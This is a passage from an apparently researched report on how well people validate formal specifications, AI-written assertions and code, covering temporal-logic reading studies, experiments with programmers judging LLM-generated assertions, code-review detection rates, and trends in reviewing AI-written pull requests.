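| Symposium group, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

The two studies used different questions, so the symposium group wasn't necessarily worse than the earlier researchers. But people who work with temporal logic still misread a noticeable share of short formulas.

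Many of the mistakes involved "always". Without its G, the delivery robot's rule becomes `person → X still`, which applies only to the first moment. The robot then doesn't have to stop if somebody steps in front of it a minute later. Four of the researchers misread a formula of this kind as if the G were there. People also misread "until". The formula `still U clear` requires the path to become clear eventually, but about half of the 2021 students thought a formula of this kind also allowed waiting forever.

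The follow-up also contains the most encouraging result for training. One class of computer science students in Britain, on a course about planning and temporal logic, got 92% of their answers right on the standard version of the test, which they did as homework after a lecture. Regular practice may help others too. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free website that tracks a learner's mistakes and sets questions to target them. About 254 people had used it by April 2025, and 23% of their 2,261 answers were wrong. That figure combines beginners' first attempts with later ones, so it doesn't show how much anyone improved.

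All of these tasks are easier than validating a rule. A student can translate the toy rule into perfect English, which is all a reading test requires, without noticing the losing path. Greenman's team also asked people whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula, and they usually got this right. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found that people had more trouble when the sequence broke the formula, which looks like a milder form of acceptance bias.

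### Objections to the experiments

Hurley and colleagues chose capture the flag because winning is easy to define exactly, and they needed correct answers to mark against. One objection is that the game is nothing like running a real robot. It also doesn't need a human validator, since a computer could find a losing path in the toy example at once. But the game stood in for aims that are much harder to write down, such as telling a robot to "watch out for nearby cyclists". The researchers argue that if people can't check rules against a simple aim, they will do no better with a complicated one.

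That is probably true for the same readers, but a warehouse manager knows how robots behave on the warehouse floor and which accidents have happened there, whereas the participants had only just learned the game. This knowledge could make it easier to think of a losing path. It could also lead the manager to assume wrongly that the robot will hurry because the robots in that warehouse always have. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

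The short training is a more serious limitation. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that everyone was new to the task, including the specialists, who seldom check specifications by hand in their work. They suggest that practice in breaking rules might help more than practice in writing them, and that auditors and lawyers may have useful habits for this. The British students' results show that a good course can teach people to read formulas. We don't know whether a course could also teach them to find what a formula wrongly allows, because both MIT experiments trained and tested people in a single session.

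The experiments also included too few specialists, thirteen in one and seven in the other, to give a good estimate of how accurately specialists validate rules or how much better they are than everyone else. The evidence is much stronger that people with brief training do not validate even short rules reliably enough to be trusted with a robot's safety.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either experiment. The result nearest to a contrary one comes from *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), which tested a system on people with no background in logic. The system searches video clips of an AI agent at work. In a driving simulation, for example, users can choose from menus to see clips in which the car starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4, and the software turns these choices into temporal logic. Users were able to understand and write such queries. In a separate debugging task,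 people with some knowledge of AI did better with the system than with a fixed selection of clips.

This shows that ordinary users can work with simple temporal conditions when the interface hides the notation. But a search only has to find some matching clips, whereas validation concerns every path a rule allows. The clips also show only what the agent has done. An agent that had learned to go straight to the target would never pause in the middle of the top row, so no clip would show that its rule permits the loss at step 5.

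### Software that looks for the bad case

If people are poor at thinking of losing paths, software could look for them instead. Even logicians find this kind of help useful. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how a team with backgrounds in logic used STL Debugger to help write STL formulas for dangerous driving situations. The tool generates examples of what a formula allows, so the writer can compare them with what they intended and revise the formula.

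The difficulty is choosing which examples to show. Hurley and colleagues propose using STL's measure of how narrowly a path obeys a rule. If a robot must stay at least 5 metres from people, a path that comes within 5.1 metres obeys with a margin of 0.1 metres. Paths with the smallest margins might be the edge cases that a person should see.

This would work for some rules but not for the toy one. There, the straight path and the losing path both have a margin of zero, because each stays on the edge of the permitted rows during steps 0 to 4 and just reaches the target. The loss happens at step 5, when the requirement to stay in the top row no longer applies, so it doesn't affect the margin. To pick out the losing path, the software would need a formula saying that being next to the opponent is bad. Somebody would have to write that formula, and then it would need checking too.

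People could also avoid reading formulas altogether. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a system in which a person only labels example runs and answers questions in ordinary language, and the software works out the rule. If the software displayed the path in the table, anyone who knew the game could see that the robot loses at step 5. But the software would first have to select that path from millions of others.

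## Checking assertions about what a program does

Most people in the temporal-logic experiments had to learn a new notation before they could judge any rules. Programmers don't have to do this for assertions, which they write in a language they already use. If an assertion doesn't hold when the program reaches it, the program stops with an error. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) studied postconditions in *Formalizing Natural Language Intent into Program Specifications via Large Language Models*. A postcondition is an assertion that relates a function's inputs to its output and must hold whenever the function finishes successfully.

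Suppose someone asks an AI for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could return [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], with no 2 at all. If the person wants the second, this postcondition rules out the first:

`assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)`

For example, an assertion about a function might require every number in the result to occur exactly once in the original list. A person can check this assertion without reading the function, however long it is. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that people should supervise AI-written code this way in general. A model would translate the user's request into short, checkable conditions, the user would confirm them, and software would check the code against them. Lahiri grants that only the user can say whether the conditions are right.

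A correct condition can still fail to catch wrong programs. A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the condition above, since an empty list contains no number that breaks it. Endres and colleagues therefore judge a postcondition by its correctness, meaning that no right answer violates it, and its completeness, which increases with the number of wrong programs that violate it.

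### One assertion with two errors

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues begin with a function called `has_close_elements`. It takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and should return True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. A language model wrote a postcondition for it that amounts to this, with `ret` for the function's answer:

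```python
assert not ret or any(abs(a - b) < threshold
                      for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

The assertion means that if the answer is True, some pair of different numbers must be closer together than the threshold. Three cases show what is wrong with it.

| Numbers | Threshold | Right answer | Function's answer | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.2 | 0.5 | True | True | Passes |
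| 2.0, 2.0 | 0.5 | True | True | Fails |
| 1.0, 1.2 | 0.5 | True | False | Passes |

In the second row, the two numbers are 0 apart, so True is correct. But `a != b` compares the numbers' values when it should compare their positions in the list, so the assertion skips this pair and reports an error in a function that works. In the third row, the function is wrong but the assertion passes, because it checks nothing when the function returns False, so a function that always returned False would always pass.

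This version fixes both errors:

```python
assert ret == any(abs(a - b) < threshold
                  for i, a in enumerate(numbers)
                  for j, b in enumerate(numbers) if i != j)
```

Here `i` and `j` are positions, and the condition covers both answers. But it nearly repeats the function itself, so a reviewer would save no effort by reading it instead of the code. Endres and colleagues noticed that models tended to write postconditions like this, and asked for simpler ones that described only one aspect of the function. GPT-4's postconditions were then correct about three-quarters of the time, up from about two-thirds. But the correct ones caught, on average, only a little over half of a set of buggy programs, down from more than four-fifths.

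### How 86 programmers judged assertions

Endres also worked with Kaufman and colleagues on the experiment that tested whether people can do this kind of review. They recruited 86 people who could read Python, about two-thirds of them professional developers. They took 26 short functions from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, and paired each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions for the earlier study.

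Each participant judged ten assertions. For each one, they saw the assertion, the function, an English description of what the function should do, and usually a comment explaining the assertion. They could assume the function worked. They decided whether the assertion described the function correctly, then rated how completely it did so and how confident they were.

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. Programming experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions and use of AI tools did not predict accuracy either.

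People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for people who wrongly accepted one. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that participants may have been inclined to trust AI-written assertions, or that finding a fault may be harder than confirming that an assertion is correct.

The averages conceal large differences between functions. These are the three with the biggest gap between the two scores and the two with the smallest:

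| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Rejected the incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 10% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 18% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 82% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 75% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 60% |

Most people rejected both `match_parens` assertions, so acceptance bias can't explain all the results. Only about 14 people read each assertion, so the 10% for `common` may be a single person.

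The function `common` should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. With `a` and `b` for the two lists, this is the assertion that nearly everyone wrongly accepted:

`assert ret == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and ret.count(v) == 1])`

If `a` is [1, 1, 2] and `b` is [1, 4], the correct answer is [1]. The assertion goes through `a`, finds two 1s that are also in `b`, and compares [1] with [1, 1], so it fails even though the function is correct. The condition `ret.count(v) == 1` appears to remove repeats, but it counts how often each value occurs in the answer, which has no repeats, rather than in `a`.

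The correct assertion for `common` is also weak, because an empty list always satisfies it. It requires only that the list be sorted, have no repeats, and contain only elements that appear in both inputs. Participants had some sense of such gaps, since they tended to rate assertions that caught more buggy programs as more complete. But the correlation was only 0.18, which is too weak to rely on their rating of any particular assertion.

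Good ratings don't show that readers would notice a mistake. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated one system's AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions, both for helping them understand the code and for capturing what it should do. Those ratings are useful evidence about the specifications, but Kaufman's participants were also content with many wrong assertions.

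### What a reader's approval is worth

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 assertions are wrong. A reader who performs like the average participant accepts 665 of the 900 correct assertions and 51 of the 100 incorrect ones. Of the 716 accepted assertions, 7.1% are therefore wrong, compared with 10% before the review. The reader also rejects 235 correct assertions, nearly five for every error caught.

More readers would help, but less than the average catch rate implies. If three people judge independently and each catches the average 49% of errors, all three miss an error 13% of the time (0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51). All three would miss the incorrect assertion for `common`, which 10% of readers caught, 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If half of all errors were that hard and readers caught 88% of the rest, the average would still be 49%, but about 37% of errors would get past all three. And if one objection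 from any of the three blocked an assertion, only 40% of the correct ones would pass.

These calculations assume that people would do as well at work as they did in the experiment. They might do worse, because the experiment's functions were short and self-contained, and a single assertion could describe most of what each one did. Kaufman and colleagues expect longer programs to make the problem worse, which seems likely. Half the assertions in the experiment were wrong, whereas errors in real work may be rare enough that people stop looking for them. But programmers might also do better at work, where they normally run code as well as read it.

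The assertions also came from models now several generations old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

### English comments

An obvious way to help is to explain each assertion in English. Before the study, Kaufman and colleagues registered a prediction that comments would improve accuracy, depending on how good they were. They used four kinds. For the correct assertion about `common`, the kinds differed like this:

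| Comment | How it differed from the assertion |
|---|---|
| Exact | No difference in meaning |
| Under-specified | Left out that the result has no repeats |
| Over-specified | Added that each element appears exactly once in each input |
| Incorrect | Required every shared element, which the assertion doesn't, and left out the sorting and the repeats |

A fifth group of items had no comment. Comments did not significantly improve accuracy over having none, even when they were exact. People spent longer on items with exact comments, about 115 seconds compared with 94.

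Under-specified comments significantly lowered accuracy relative to exact ones. Participants were right 54.3% of the time with under-specified comments and 62.7% with no comment, yet they were more confident with the under-specified comments (4.25 out of 5, against 3.99). The harm is less certain than the lack of benefit, because Kaufman and colleagues made several comparisons and this one only just reached significance. With roughly 140 answers for each kind of comment, the experiment could also have missed a gain of a few percentage points.

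Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) had more success with comments in *Viverra*, but on a different task. In their system, a language model writes a C program and assertions about it. Model checkers, which search systematically for a run that breaks a condition, then test the assertions on a version of the program in which each loop repeats at most five times. The system writes English comments from the assertions that pass.

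Wu and colleagues asked crowdworkers with IT experience one multiple-choice question each about a program, shown with or without these comments. Accuracy was higher with comments on eight of the ten questions. On a question about the order in which a program printed the points in a connected part of a network, everyone with comments answered correctly, compared with 40% of those without.

Each question was based on an assertion in the comments, so people could look up the answer. Software had already checked that the comments were true, whereas Kaufman's participants had to judge that themselves. Together the two experiments suggest that English comments are more useful for passing on facts that software has verified than for helping people find errors. Even then, readers have to work out what the comments leave out, and Wu and colleagues warn that partial guarantees may mislead people into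 thinking the whole program is correct.

### How people looked for errors

Kaufman and colleagues asked ten other programmers to think aloud while they judged assertions for the five functions in the earlier table. Some compared the assertion with the description or the code, one clause at a time. Others traced the data through it step by step, tried examples that should pass, tried examples that might fail, or went by intuition. Most used more than one of these methods.

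Comparing the description and the assertion clause by clause works well when the assertion omits a requirement. The incorrect assertion for `any_int` doesn't require all the inputs to be integers, and a reader who checks each requirement will notice. The same method would probably lead a reader to accept the incorrect assertion for `common`. The description asks for sorted, unique elements common to both lists, and the assertion has code that seems to match each word. The reader has to try an example with a repeated number in the first list to see that one piece of this code does the wrong thing.

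People used such counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that an assertion was wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a mistake and were confirming it. Someone who sees nothing suspicious has little reason to look for a case that fails, much like the temporal-logic readers who may have stopped at the first winning plan.

Intuition was the least reliable method. Participants relied on it at least partly for 12 of the 50 answers, including seven of the 11 that were wrong. One participant said, "I can't think of how I'm not right," after finding no fault with an assertion.

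Some kinds of assertion were easier to judge than others, and the easy ones were not always weak. The percentages below are Endres and colleagues' figures for the share of bugs that each kind caught, counting only mistakes a model had made while trying to write the function properly:

| Kind of assertion | Example | Bugs caught | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | The answer is a whole number | 14% | Better |
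| Arithmetic equality | The first element is twice the input | 82% | Better |
| Implication | If the text has no A, the answer is False | 58% | Worse |

So an AI could make review easier by using equations where possible and avoiding "if … then" conditions. But Kaufman's comparison of the different kinds of assertions was exploratory, and nobody has tried writing the same requirement in both forms.

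### Why short code misleads

The proposal to review assertions depends partly on the idea that short code is easy to read. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, tested 73 people and found that extremely small patterns could make them mistake what a program does. They called these patterns "atoms of confusion". *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) gives misleading indentation as an example. Here is a version for the delivery robot, in C:

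```c
if (person)
    if (moving)
        stop();
else
    go();
```

C ignores indentation and attaches `else` to the nearest `if`, so the robot goes when it is standing still and a person is in front of it. The layout wrongly suggests that the robot goes when nobody is in front of it.

Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the experiment in Java with 132 students. For seven of the 14 patterns they studied, students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make a mistake than with a plainer version of the same code. Such patterns are also common in professional software, where *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) found one every 23 lines on average in 14 popular C and C++ projects. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites a survey in which most programmers recognised certain patterns as confusing but were often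 reluctant to rewrite code that worked.

The `a != b` in the assertion about close numbers misleads in a similar way. In English, "two different numbers" can mean numbers at two positions in a list or two unequal values, and a reader who assumes the first meaning may not notice that the code uses the second. Standard measures of the assertions' complexity did not explain why Kaufman's participants missed so many errors.

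Expectations also affect how people read code. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students who had taken one programming course. The students first read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read an AI-written version, which had a bug in half the cases, and predicted what that code would return for the same inputs.

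One function should reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "ab" and "ca", it should return "ac" and "ba". A faulty version reverses the words again after sorting, so it returns "ca" and "ab". A student who thinks about the function's purpose will answer "ac" and "ba" for both versions.

Students got all three predictions right in 59% of tasks when working from the description, but in only 32.5% when working from the code. They did significantly worse when the code had a bug. Of the 32 students, 29 made at least one wrong prediction about the code that matched their prediction from the description, even though Zi and colleagues had told them to expect bugs. Only three said afterwards that they had assumed the code would work as described.

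These were beginners, and many also struggled with unfamiliar Python, such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word. Professionals know the notation, but Kaufman's results suggest that people who know the language still tend to assume that code does what it should.

### Judging examples

People may find it easier to judge a single case than a general condition. Few readers caught the mistake in the assertion about close numbers, but most could probably say whether 2.0 and 2.0 are less than 0.5 apart. A tool called TiCoder uses this idea by having a language model write several candidate programs and several tests. It runs every test on every program and shows the user a test on which the programs disagree. The best test splits the programs evenly, because either answer from the user then eliminates about half of them.

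Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this approach on 15 programmers. Each did three tasks, and in each task had to find the one correct program among five that a model might have written. They used a different assistant each time:

| Assistant | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Showed all five programs | 40% |
| First asked whether two proposed tests were right | 84% |
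| First asked for the correct output of two tests | 64% |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was significant, unlike the one from 40% to 64%. Participants also found the work less demanding with either kind of test, and took no longer. But the tests usually eliminated one or two wrong programs before participants started reading, which accounts for some of the gain. Fakhoury and colleagues also chose tasks in which the tests were sure to expose a bug.

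One task involved finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people who accepted a correct 0 might not have caught an incorrect 3. But on another task, the proposed answers were wrong and everyone rejected them. A mistake at this stage is serious because the tool then discards every program that behaves correctly on that test.

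Software can also use examples to check an assertion. It could run `has_close_elements` on many short lists until the assertion failed on the function's output, then show the user the case with 2.0 and 2.0 and ask whether the function or the assertion was right. This would not reveal the assertion's other error, because checking too little never makes an assertion fail on a correct output. To find that kind of error, Lahiri suggests changing a correct output to a wrong one and seeing whether the assertion still passes.

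Lahiri gives an example specification in Dafny, a language for verified programs, for the same task as `common`. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated check found that an empty list always satisfied it.

Both methods need something reliable to compare the assertion with. If one model wrote both the function and the assertion, and skipped equal numbers in each, the two would agree on every list, and the software would never show anyone the case with 2.0 and 2.0.

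## How many errors code review finds

Without a reliable condition to check a program against, people have to read the program itself. Programmers have reviewed each other's code for half a century, and researchers have measured the results for almost as long, so code review is the longest record of how well people with training audit an exact text. Code, like a formal trace, has a fixed meaning that a machine follows exactly, but unlike a trace, it has no kernel to confirm that it is right.

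### Inspection and modern review

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the formal version, which IBM used. About four people inspect a program: its designer, its coder, a tester, and a trained moderator, usually from another project. Each studies the material alone, then they meet and one of them talks through the program, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. When someone finds an error, the moderator writes it down and the team moves on without trying to fix it. The moderator later checks the corrections, and if they changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

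Code inspection is slow. For systems software, Fagan allowed an hour of preparation for every 125 lines and an hour of meeting for every 150. Teams found fewer errors after two hours, so he limited them to two two-hour sessions a day. At these rates, four people would spend about 59 person-hours inspecting 1,000 lines, not including time to correct errors.

Most organisations now use a lighter process. The author proposes a change on a website that shows the old and new code side by side. Reviewers comment when they have time, and the author revises the change until they approve it. There is no meeting, and nobody has to follow every branch. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) point out in *Less is More* that this avoids much of the inefficiency of inspections but also drops the checks that kept them reliable. Results from one kind of review may therefore not apply to the other.

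### What a detection rate measures

Fagan's best-known figure, an 82% detection rate for inspections, comes from a program of 4,439 statements at the insurance company Aetna. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements, the programmers' own tests found another 8, and acceptance testing and six months of use found no more. But the rate counts only errors that somebody eventually found. If another 10 per thousand had stayed hidden, the true rate would have been 68%.

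To count what reviewers miss, experimenters plant errors in a program or choose one whose errors they already know. These errors may be easier or harder to find than those in real work. The resulting percentages can also mean two different things. Suppose a program has two errors, and half of all reviewers find the first while nobody finds the second. The average reviewer finds 25% of the errors. Five reviewers working separately would almost certainly find the first error between them, but adding more reviewers would not help find the second.

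Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, asked 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students to look for 34 known errors in four small programs. Everyone used three methods: reading the code to work out what it did, testing it against its specification, and running tests that together executed every statement.

The professionals found the most errors, and found them fastest, by reading the code, even though they mostly used specification-based testing at work and the programs had no comments. Among the students, reading did no better than specification-based testing. People who read the code also gave the most accurate estimates of how many errors they had found. This is more encouraging than the result of the assertion experiment, in which programmers were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

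### Telling reviewers what to look for

Suppose a company's software uses this function to book holidays:

```python
def book_holiday(employee, days):
    if days <= employee.days_left:
        employee.days_left -= days
```

An employee who books −5 days passes the check and gains five days of holiday. Every line does what it appears to do, so a reviewer will notice the problem only if they think to try a negative number.

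In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested whether reviewers would notice a flaw like this. They gave 146 people, mostly software developers, about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. For 66 people, the code failed to check for a negative number. The other 80 got a version that pasted whatever the user typed into a database command, a flaw that allows SQL injection. Typing `' OR '1'='1` in place of an employee number could make the database return every employee's record.

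After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

| Flaw | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Negative number | 14 | 7 | 45 |

Without prompting, 65% of reviewers found the SQL injection vulnerability, but only 21% found the one involving a negative number. Checking the input fixes both, but SQL injection is a well-known attack with a recognisable form, whereas reviewers had to think of the other attack themselves. The warning helped nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection vulnerability and about one in seven of those who had missed the other. Some participants found an ordinary bug, which the researchers had planted to check that people were making an effort, and mistook it for the vulnerability.

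In the 2022 experiment, the instructions differed from the start. Each of the 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote the user's private details to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can now break quickly.

| Instructions | People | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
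|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

People were much more likely to find security flaws when asked to look for them. Braz and colleagues call this an eightfold increase, but that figure refers to the odds of finding a flaw, not the percentage of people who found one. One participant who missed the log flaw without this instruction admitted concentrating on the code's structure and readability. The only one who found it worked at a bank that warned its staff about this exact mistake.

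The checklists added no significant benefit, although both contained items that pointed to the two flaws and participants had to go through every item. This may be because a checklist can direct people to the password code but can't help them much if they don't know that MD5 is weak. Several people who had been told to look for security problems said they missed the MD5 flaw because they lacked the knowledge. People who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the log flaw, but not significantly more likely to find the MD5 flaw. A careful reader can work out from the code that private details are going into a log, but has to know already that MD5 has been broken.

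Even with the right instructions, about half the participants missed the log flaw in a fairly short piece of code. In an earlier experiment, published in 2013 and cited by Braz and colleagues, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known ones. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of them may have been more willing to report a flaw rather than better at recognizing one.

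### What Chromium OS reviewers missed

Participants in these experiments had never seen the code before and would never have to use it. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 real reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that approved a change containing one. The reviews came from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system.

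They found the successful reviews by searching comments for words such as "overflow" and then reading the results. To find the failures, they started from security bugs that developers had later fixed and traced them back to the changes that introduced them. Because they collected the two groups separately, 516 out of 890 isn't a detection rate. But the groups contain very different kinds of defect:

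| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between simultaneous tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Giving access to the wrong people | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 |

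Reviewers tended to catch defects that they could see in a few lines. For example, some C functions copy text without checking that it will fit, so a reviewer can recognize the risk from the function's name. To notice that a program uses memory after releasing it, a reviewer may have to know what several distant parts of the code do and in what order. The search may have exaggerated the contrast, because its keywords included "race", "deadlock" and "leak", which would find comments about coordination and resources more reliably than a comment such as "who is allowed to call this?".

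Paul and colleagues also looked for features of a review that predicted whether it would catch the defect. The best predictor was the number of directories the change touched, and reviewers were more likely to miss the defect as that number rose. If the change fixed an earlier bug, the odds of catching the defect were 4.55 times as high, perhaps because reviewers were more careful with code that had already caused problems.

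Reviewers also did better on files they had often reviewed before, and slightly better on code by authors whose work they knew. But those who had done the most reviews overall did worse. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been tired or in a hurry, or that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach people to find security defects. Having more reviewers made no significant difference.

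Longer reviews were also more likely to have caught the defect, but this doesn't show that more time would have helped. Paul and colleagues measured review length as the time until the author merged or abandoned the change. Catching a defect lengthens that time, because the author then has to fix it.

Reviewers may also miss security defects because they are thinking about something else, as most people in the 2022 experiment's uninstructed group probably were. *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the related browser project, concerned security.

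### Reviewing since AI began writing the code

All of this research concerns code that people wrote. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured how review has changed since early 2024, when programmers did not yet have AI agents that could write whole changes. They examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's shared code, in 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI.

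| Merged pull requests | Measure | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of AI use | Reviewed by another person | 77% | 79% |
| | Comments per 1,000 lines reviewed | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Signs of AI use | Reviewed by another person | – | 71% |
| | Comments per 1,000 lines reviewed | – | 1.44 |
| From very high-volume accounts | Reviewed by another person | 49% | 20% |

People still review most changes, but they leave less than half as many comments per line as before. Much of the drop is because changes are bigger. Based on the study's monthly figures, the average reviewed change with no sign of AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell only from 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with signs of AI use averaged about 770 lines and also got 1.1 comments.

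The typical regular contributor submitted 17,720 lines in the second quarter of 2026, nearly three times as many as in early 2024. At Fagan's pace, a team would need 118 hours of meetings to inspect that much code, plus 142 hours of preparation for each member. These line counts include deletions and automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read so closely, but even a fraction of the lines would be too many for a formal inspection.

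Reviewers may be leaving fewer comments because the code is cleaner or because automated tools have already dealt with the small points, rather than because they are paying less attention. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as suggestive and don't claim to have measured understanding. Their figures for AI use are a minimum, because many tools leave no trace, so some of the changes with "no sign of AI use" must be partly AI-written.

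The drop in review looks more alarming among the 42 high-volume accounts, each of which merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Their share of all merged changes rose from under 5% to 15%. But the researchers chose these accounts by volume and didn't establish how much of their work came from AI. Review of their pull requests also fell less, to around 40%, in repositories that were active throughout the study.

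Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend in a different sample of public projects. In mid-2025, people merged more than half of the AI agents' pull requests in these projects without human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen to about 14%, much the same as for human-written changes.

For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such data can show what is changing but not why.

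Neither study shows how many errors reviewers catch in AI-written code. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, expects reviewers to do badly, citing research from other fields in which people accepted wrong suggestions from automated systems and overlooked problems the systems had missed. The experiments on AI-written assertions and short functions fit this expectation, but they didn't also test reviewers on the same errors under a human author's name, so they can't show whether people are worse at reviewing AI's work or just bad at this kind of task.

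### What a kernel changes

In Lean, somebody could prove that the holiday function never lets an employee overdraw:

```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance days : Int) (h : days ≤ balance) :
    0 ≤ balance - days := by omega
```

The kernel accepts this, and no reviewer needs to check the arithmetic. But `Int` includes negative numbers, so the theorem also covers an employee who books −5 days and gains five. A reviewer has to notice this problem in the theorem, just as in the Python. If the function were written in Lean and took `days` as a natural number, Lean would reject a call that passes −5. This small change would rule out the error everywhere in the program, which no amount of reviewing can do, but somebody would still have to think of it.

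The Chromium defects suggest that such guarantees would help most with memory errors. A proof could rule out using a resource after releasing it, a defect that reviewers often missed because the evidence was spread across the program. A proof could also show that only managers can open a certain file, but not whether managers should be able to open it, so access-control defects are likely to survive as mistakes in the specification.

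A kernel also greatly reduces how much people must read. At Fagan's pace, a team would need about 287,000 hours of meetings to inspect Axiom's whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions that fix the theorem's meaning would take 37 hours, plus 45 hours of preparation for each member. Fagan's figures are for 1970s systems software, and definitions in advanced algebra would surely take longer. Still, an organisation could pay to have the definitions inspected if it could find four people able to read them.

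Those readers would probably share some of the weaknesses of code reviewers. A formal statement can depend on definitions in many files, just as some changes in Chromium OS touched many directories. Knowing what to look for should help these readers too. A reviewer who knows how Lean subtracts natural numbers will be suspicious of a minus sign, as the bank employee was of a log message.

A general warning may help less. Participants in the MIT experiments knew that some of the robot rules were invalid, but many still failed to identify them. They were much like the people who knew that the holiday code had a vulnerability but never thought of a negative number.

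Errors that reviewers miss in code often come to light later, when a program crashes or somebody attacks it, so researchers can count them. A theorem with an unwanted hypothesis doesn't crash, and the error can go unnoticed in a library for years until somebody needs a case that the hypothesis excludes.

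## What tests with users show about AI explanations and reasoning traces

Programmers who review code and specialists who check Lean statements read the exact text that the machine uses. Most people who deal with an AI system get something easier to read, such as a list of the factors behind a decision or the model's written reasoning. Researchers in explainable AI have tested such explanations for about a decade, often on people with no special training.

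### What counts as a test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They divided the possible tests into three levels. Suppose a company wants to know whether a list of rules explains its delivery robot well:

| Level | Who takes part | Possible test for the robot |
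|---|---|---|
| Real task | People who will use the explanation in their work | Supervisors decide which robots are fit for use, and researchers count the unsafe ones they approve |
| Simplified task | Anybody | Volunteers read the rules and predict what the robot will do next |
| Proxy task | Nobody | Software counts the rules, and fewer is better |

Counting rules takes almost no effort, but a short list can still confuse people. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommended such measures mainly where experiments with people had already shown that they work. For tests on real tasks, they wanted researchers to compare the machine's explanations with ones people had written.

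They also argued that people need explanations mainly when nobody can write down everything they want from a system. For example, no one can list every situation in which a robot might hurt somebody, so a supervisor reads its rules to look for dangers the specification left out. A good test would measure whether readers notice what is missing, but most experiments have tested something easier.

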